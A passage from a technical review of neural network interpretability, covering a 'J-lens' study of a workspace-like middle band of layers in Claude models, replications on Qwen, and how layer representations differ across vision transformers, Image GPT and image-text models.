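At $\alpha = 0$ the input is country B, at $\alpha = 1$ it is country A, and in between it is no real token. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer they measured how far the stream had moved from its value for B towards its value for A. Writing $h_\alpha$ for the stream at that layer, this is

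$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}$$

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about L38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some threshold. For the mixture that was most ambiguous on average, most sentences gave values near 0.5 in early layers but near 0 or 1 by the middle of the workspace band. The model had resolved the mixture to one country in some sentences and to the other in the rest.

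This is the best evidence that something changes in the model itself around the first boundary, but the change is gradual. If the stream simply followed the mixture, $\alpha$ would have to increase by 0.8 to take $s$ from 10% to 90%. The researchers measured this increase separately for the part of the stream along J-lens directions and for the remainder, and in both it shrank steeply between about L21 and L42. Much of the sharpening therefore happens before the workspace band begins.

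The switch might also have a simpler explanation than entry into a workspace. The model has to identify the word it is reading, so it must choose between two words when given a mixed embedding. In Llama 2 7B, whole words were easiest to recover between about 15% and 50% of the way through the layers, which includes the range where the switch sharpens in Sonnet.

In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper didn't demonstrate sudden, all-or-none entry. They now accept that the new analysis suggests it, but the test they proposed was slightly different. It would vary the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, and check whether its representation switches on at a threshold.

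### How much the middle layers hold

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the stream as a weighted sum of them, adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 active vectors throughout the workspace band. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could. As *J-Space* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, points out, this doesn't mean that they take up 10% of the model's dimensions or carry 10% of its information.

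A single word can account for several of the 25 vectors. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, about six of the words were visible somewhere in the band at any one time, and only one or two at a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache therefore think that 25 overstates the number of separate ideas. Butlin's group points out that the J-lens can also undercount, because it has one vector per token and so misses concepts that have no token of their own.

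This small part of the stream has a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for each hidden concept, such as China, without using the lens, by averaging the stream over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split that direction into a part made of J-lens vectors, usually 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping only the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens components fixed.

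The researchers passed SAE feature directions through the lens to see what the remaining variance might represent. They counted a feature as part of the reportable content if it gave a few words much higher scores than all others, but excluded features that mostly predict the next token. The share of qualifying features began to rise near the first boundary and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

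One qualifying feature had "limit" in several forms and languages among its top words. It fired on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". Low-scoring features mostly dealt with syntax and format. One tracked the variable in a loop that counts down, another tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third tracked the section headings of academic papers.

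Liu and Deng couldn't tell whether the middle-layer features that matched no tokens in Gemma 2 were abstract. In Sonnet, many such features seem to do bookkeeping. But an abstract idea without a single-token name would also fall outside the J-lens, so the 15% isn't a count of abstract features.

The effect of the model's weights on J-lens directions also varies with depth. Before the workspace band, the next MLP responds to a J-lens vector about as strongly as to a random direction. Within the band it responds roughly ten times as strongly, and the response falls again near the output. MLP neurons read from these directions most in the early part of the band and write to them most in the late part. Butlin's group warns that some of this could result from how the lens selects its directions, since vectors with a large average effect on the output are likely to affect many intermediate computations.

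### Different work inside the middle band

L38 to L92 is more than half of the model, and the layers within it don't all do the same work. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Then they asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. They removed the J-lens direction for the implied answer at one of two depths:

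| Layers | Asked to name it | Asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| L38–54 | Little change | Gives the implied answer about five times as often |
| L75–92 | Names it less often | Gives the implied answer even less often than before |

The early part of the band evidently helps the model keep track of which answer to avoid, while the late part pushes it towards saying a word. Directions with the same J-lens label therefore have different effects at different depths. The result comes from 63 items that the model handled well before the intervention. Disturbing the direction for another concept in the same category by an equal amount raised the failure rate much less.

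In Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" appear in order. In the J-lens rankings, 21 came first at about L71 and 42 about eight percentage points later, while 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order without the lens. They calculated how the average stream differs when the first result is a number other than 21, then added that difference at one layer at a time. Adding it at around L71 switched the final answer to the one implied by the new number, but adding it much earlier or later had no effect. The same procedure worked for 42 at around L79, and for 49 only in the last few layers.

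This kind of evidence was missing for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. In Opus, the second step does seem to take its input from the first. In a related test on Sonnet, replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely. The layers after each result apply the remaining operations. But these tests cover only one kind of sum and don't vary the number of steps, so they can't show that longer problems use more layers.

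### Which tasks fail without the reportable content

To test what depends on the J-lens directions as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each position, over narrower or wider ranges of layers. They kept the directions for any token among the unaltered model's top ten predictions, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer.

The results split 14 tasks fairly clearly. Even with the widest range, Sonnet did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating, completing analogies, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and answering trivia questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could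 write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model stayed fluent throughout. *J-Space* adds that stronger removals, or removals in later layers, can also damage coherence, so the separation isn't absolute.

A second experiment changed the task but not the information it required. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens components for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model must therefore represent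 the language in at least one other way, which it uses for writing. The late language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B could be this kind of representation.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the five measurements that the middle layers hold something distinctive, because they show what the model uses it for. The task results are harder to interpret. Most tasks the model could still do need only a choice between given options or a copied phrase, while most of those it failed require it to produce new words. The experiments spare the current top predictions but can still remove words that the model is preparing to write several tokens later, so some of the damage to summaries and sonnets could come from losing those words rather than an ability to reason.

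Removing J-lens directions also differs from deleting single layers of Llama and Qwen, which mostly spared summaries.

### The bands in open models

Gurnee and colleagues note that in some models the transitions are more gradual and the blocks contain smaller blocks. Sampling only 25 layers also makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Their comparison of lenses suggests that Sonnet's workspace band is itself divided. From L38 to about L58, the J-lens detects concepts that the logit lens largely misses, and from about L62 the two lenses' readings converge.

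Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers. They built the lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000, which should be enough, since Anthropic's tests showed good results with ten. Their map of similarity between layers also showed blocks, but less distinct ones. Nanda thought the middle looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five bands in total.

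Other results were similarly mixed. Swapping J-lens directions only weakly affected what Qwen reported, and telling it to think about something had a moderate effect. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic didn't. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain this.

A more basic problem with the two-step questions is that the model might represent "Paris" roughly as "France" plus a direction for capitals. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer directly, even if the model never worked out the country first. In Sonnet, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were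 too easy.

Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some shared space for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but he expects that some of the finer claims about its structure won't hold in every model. Butlin's group agrees that some representations are especially available for reports and reasoning, but isn't yet convinced that they form a single system. These representations might reach the output by several unrelated mechanisms and have little in common apart from being easy to put into words. The middle band would then be a range of layers where such representations are common, and "workspace" would be a misleading name for it.

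*J-Space* gives another example, from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. After "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This result is consistent with a middle band but doesn't test where the band begins or ends.

What the J-lens can find also depends on a model's vocabulary. Some of Qwen's tokens are Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 (roughly "what meaning"). Nanda's team found that these phrases appeared in the lens after ambiguous text, such as at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", and that "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the team weakened the directions for these phrases, Qwen recognised fewer puns and rhymed less often. They tested only two prompts of each type, chosen because the phrases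 were prominent in them. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that a lens with one direction per token can't find.

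## Image transformers: separating the effect of the architecture from that of the task

InceptionV1 and GPT-2 differ in architecture, input and training task, so any of the three could explain why their late layers do different things. Image transformers help separate these explanations because they process photographs with nearly the same layers as a language model.

The standard image transformer, Google's ViT, cuts a photograph into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 384×384-pixel photograph cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds one extra position, called CLS, that doesn't correspond to any patch. Attention and MLPs then add to the residual stream as in a language model, except that every position can attend to every other, not only to earlier ones. The model computes its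 output from the final CLS vector.

### How similar the layers are to each other

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared image transformers with convolutional ResNets. They used CKA, the similarity score that Lad and colleagues later applied to language models. CKA doesn't try to match up individual neurons. It runs the same images through two layers and makes a table for each layer of how similar it finds every pair of images. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image, the tables are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. After centring them to get $K'$ and $L'$, the score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

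$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K'_{ij}\,L'_{ij}}{\|K'\|\,\|L'\|}$$

It is 1 if both layers treat the same images as alike, even if they use completely different neurons to do so.

In the ResNets, early and late layers formed two groups that had little in common. In the transformers, even the first and last layers were fairly similar. In a direct comparison, the lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half matched about the next third. The rest of the transformer didn't closely resemble any part of the ResNet. So layers at the same relative depth can represent images differently in two architectures, even when both have learned the same task.

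Much of the similarity between the transformers' layers comes from their residual connections. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without these connections in one layer, the layers before it no longer resembled those after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when that layer was in the middle. A high CKA score between two layers may therefore only mean that the residual stream carried earlier content forward, and the later layer could still compute something new.

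The researchers also measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby parts of the image and others to the whole image, while all heads in the highest layers attended to distant parts. The output of the most local heads in the first layer was the most similar to the early layers of a ResNet. These results are for models trained on 300 million photographs. When the two larger transformers were trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million, their early layers didn't learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse.

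### From edges to objects without growing filters

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, looked at whether features still become more complex with depth when every layer can use the whole image. Like Olah's group, they generated images that strongly activate a neuron, and did this for 38 image transformers of various designs.

The method worked on MLP neurons but gave mostly meaningless patterns for the queries, keys and values of attention. In the main model, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, while the queries, keys and values have only 768 dimensions each. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that too many features share those dimensions, which is what the superposition hypothesis would predict.

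The MLP neurons progressed from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, so this order does not require a convolutional network's growing filters. But the area a unit covers still matters, because Raghu and colleagues found that it also grows in transformers, from mostly local to mostly global around the middle of the network. The transformer could have used the whole image from the start but learned to begin with small areas, so working up from local details is probably just a good way to recognise objects.

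*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds a similar progression in three image transformers, based on people's interpretations of SAE features from every layer. Features in early layers typically respond to colours and lines, and those in later layers to semantic concepts. One feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. One model was trained with class labels, one with captions and one on unlabelled photographs, so the general order doesn't depend on training with labels.

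How abstract the late features become seems to depend on the training task. In a transformer version of CLIP, which was trained with captions, Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron in layer 10 of 12 that responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons. Another responds to speakers, a record player and a performer. They didn't see neurons for such broad themes in transformers trained only to classify. However, they relied on selected examples and didn't count how common each type of neuron was.

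Until the classifier's last layer, each patch mostly keeps information about its own part of the image. For example, a layer 5 neuron fires on the gravel around a lizard but not on the lizard itself. Ghiasi and colleagues took the part of the model that predicts the class from CLS and applied it to the final vectors of individual patches instead. It was still right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% normally. The last layer evidently spreads much the same summary of the image to every position. It prepares the output, as late layers in language models do, but doesn't need to turn the summary back into patches.

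### Deleting layers from image transformers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, removed layers from trained ViT models without retraining them. They could remove any single layer except the first with little loss of accuracy, as with language models. Larger models lost less accuracy when layers were removed, and models trained on more photographs lost more, perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.

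In image transformers, removing attention did more damage than removing the same number of MLPs, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues had seen the opposite in transformers trained on text. How much a transformer relies on attention or MLPs therefore seems to depend on the input or the task, even when the architecture is the same.

They also found that in the late layers, the patch vectors changed only slightly while the CLS vector changed quickly. Preventing patches from attending to each other in the last layers hardly reduced accuracy, but doing so in the first layers reduced it severely. Early layers combine information from different patches, and late layers mostly collect the result in the CLS position, which determines the answer.

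### Predicting pixels instead of labels

A ViT classifier never has to produce anything like its input. OpenAI's Image GPT, from 2020, does. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, trained it with nearly the same code as GPT-2, but on images instead of text. They shrank each photograph to as little as 32×32 pixels and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. A photograph thus became a sequence of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and the model learned to predict each token $x_i$ from those before it:

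$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The version they studied most closely has 48 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, which makes it almost a copy of the largest GPT-2.

To find out where Image GPT represents objects, the researchers averaged the vectors at each layer over all positions and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to name the object from the average. In networks trained to classify, such probes usually get more accurate up to the last layer, because the network's final step is itself a linear classifier. In Image GPT, accuracy rose until about the middle layers and then declined on all three datasets they tried. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best layer reached 96.3%, and using the last layer instead lowered accuracy by 2.4%.

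Chen and colleagues suggest that each position in the model first gathers context to build a representation of the whole image, then uses that representation to predict the next pixel. These two phases closely resemble what the SoLU report describes in the middle and late layers of language models, although this model was trained without text.

But the probe measures only how easily a linear classifier can identify the object. The drop is small, so most of the information about objects remains available at the end. The probe also doesn't show what the late layers represent instead. Pixel colours are the obvious guess, but Chen and colleagues didn't examine individual neurons to check.

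### The same contrast in more models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, made a similar comparison across many language models and five image transformers. They tested each layer of the language models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

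To see what was special about these layers, they measured how varied the token vectors of a text are. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per token, and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue describes how much the vectors spread out in one direction. Dividing by the total gives shares $p_i$, and the measure is their entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

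With only two tokens and two dimensions, for example:

| Token vectors | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 |

In Pythia, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its input and discarding details. The drop grew larger during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

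In four of the five image transformers, unlike in language models, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs kept rising until the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked in intermediate layers, as in a language model. Skean and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from autoregressive training (learning to predict the next item in a sequence) rather than from the difference between text and images.

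The paper's results complicate this conclusion. Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, also predicts the next token but has a much flatter entropy curve than Pythia. BERT isn't autoregressive, since it fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and its entropy stays high in every layer. Yet intermediate layers outperform the last one in both models, so they can have this advantage without a marked dip in entropy.

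The measure also depends on the length of the vectors. Two tokens at (100, 0) and (0, 1) differ in direction as much as those in the first row of the table, but their entropy is only about 0.001 because the longer one dominates. A dip in entropy could come from a few very long vectors, even if the layer is no more abstract.

AIM is also only one model, and its pattern is mild. According to *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), which introduced AIM, the best features for recognition are about two-thirds of the way through the network, but those in deeper layers remain strong.

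### Whether the task explains the return to concrete content

The transformer architecture alone doesn't make late layers return to concrete content. ViT has much the same layers as GPT-2, but its object recognition keeps improving from layer to layer through the late layers. The evidence for this is good because it comes from several models and from probes, neurons and SAE features.

There is less evidence that predicting raw input is what causes the return. Image GPT is the best case because it shares its architecture with GPT-2 and its kind of input with ViT:

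| Model | Architecture | Input | Training task | Best layers for classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | Photographs | Name the object | Near the end |
| ViT | Transformer | Photographs | Name the object | Near the end |
| Image GPT | Transformer | Photographs | Predict the next pixel | Middle |
| Pythia | Transformer | Text | Predict the next token | Often near the middle |

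ViT and Image GPT differ in more than their task, however. Image GPT's attention reaches only earlier positions, and its images are much smaller.

Two of the image transformers that Skean and colleagues tested, MAE and BEiT, learn by filling in hidden patches, yet their last layers are still the best for recognising objects. Neither is a clear counterexample to the explanation. MAE has a separate decoder that reconstructs the pixels, and researchers discard it after training, so the layers they test never have to reconstruct the pixels themselves. BEiT has no such decoder, but it predicts a code for each patch instead of the pixels. BEiT does show, however, that predicting parts of the input doesn't always make the middle layers best.

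Other studies of models trained on hidden patches confirm that the task matters, but they also show that the results depend heavily on the test. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports that early layers played the key role in models that filled in hidden patches, while later layers did in models trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced MAE, reports that a linear classifier's accuracy on a model's features has little to do with the model's accuracy after further training. A layer's features can therefore give poor results with a linear classifier and still contain much that is useful.

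Late layers, then, probably become more concrete when they have to produce the raw input, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A better test would be to train two identical transformers on the same photographs, one to predict labels and one to predict pixels, and compare their SAE features at every layer. If the explanation is right, features for local colours and edges should become common again near the end of the pixel-predicting model only.

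### Images and text in the same layers

Image-text models pass the output of an image transformer to a language model, which then processes patches and words in the same residual stream. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) notes that the widely used LLaVA models take this output from a late layer, commonly the second-to-last. The combined model writes only text, so it has to convert its internal representations back into word tokens but never into pixels.

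Liao, Yang and Wei trained SAEs on four layers of one such model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (July 2026). Ordinary SAEs process each patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also fire on the grass. Liao and colleagues grouped patches that lie close together and attend to each other, then added penalties that push each feature to fire across one group and not on the others.

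They collected the image regions and words that activated each feature most, had other Qwen models describe what these had in common, and grouped the descriptions into topics. Word clouds show the main topics at each layer. The last column below gives the share of features for which the image and text descriptions agreed, among features that respond to both:

| Layer | Examples from images | Examples from text | Agreement |
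|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fluffy, vehicle | assistant, helpful | 34% |
| 10 | airport, stadium | competitive, intensity | 37% |
| 15 | beak, torso, gothic, ornate | product, brand, athlete, child | 35% |
| 20 | foot, head, mesh | theme, betrayal, biblical | 32% |

Liao and colleagues see a shift from concrete perception to abstract concepts that images and text increasingly share. The text topics fit the shift from concrete to abstract fairly well, since "betrayal" is more abstract than "product", but the image topics don't, because "foot" and "head" are hardly more abstract than "airport". The topics "assistant" and "helpful" at layer 5 may reflect Qwen's standard instructions, which begin by describing the model as a helpful assistant, rather than what early layers do.

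The agreement figures also suggest that the overlap between images and text doesn't grow in later layers, since they are highest at layer 10 and lowest at layer 20. Some features have clear but unrelated meanings in images and text, such as one that responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Others have matching meanings, even as early as layer 5, where one feature responds both to pictures of a tall, ornate clock tower and to the words "Big Ben".

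Word clouds can show which topics come up often in the descriptions of a layer's features, but not how strongly the model relies on them or how abstract the features are. The method also favours objects over textures or whole scenes, because Liao and colleagues selected image examples whose active patches lined up with a single region. The text consisted of one-sentence captions written by another model, so features for grammar, code or long arguments had little chance to appear.

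The results also depend on which SAE is used. At layer 15, 68% of the ordinary SAE's features responded to both images and text, compared with 40% for the new version. Layer 20 is only about 70% of the way through the model's 28 language layers, so the study can't show whether text features become tied to particular words again near the output while image features stay as they are.
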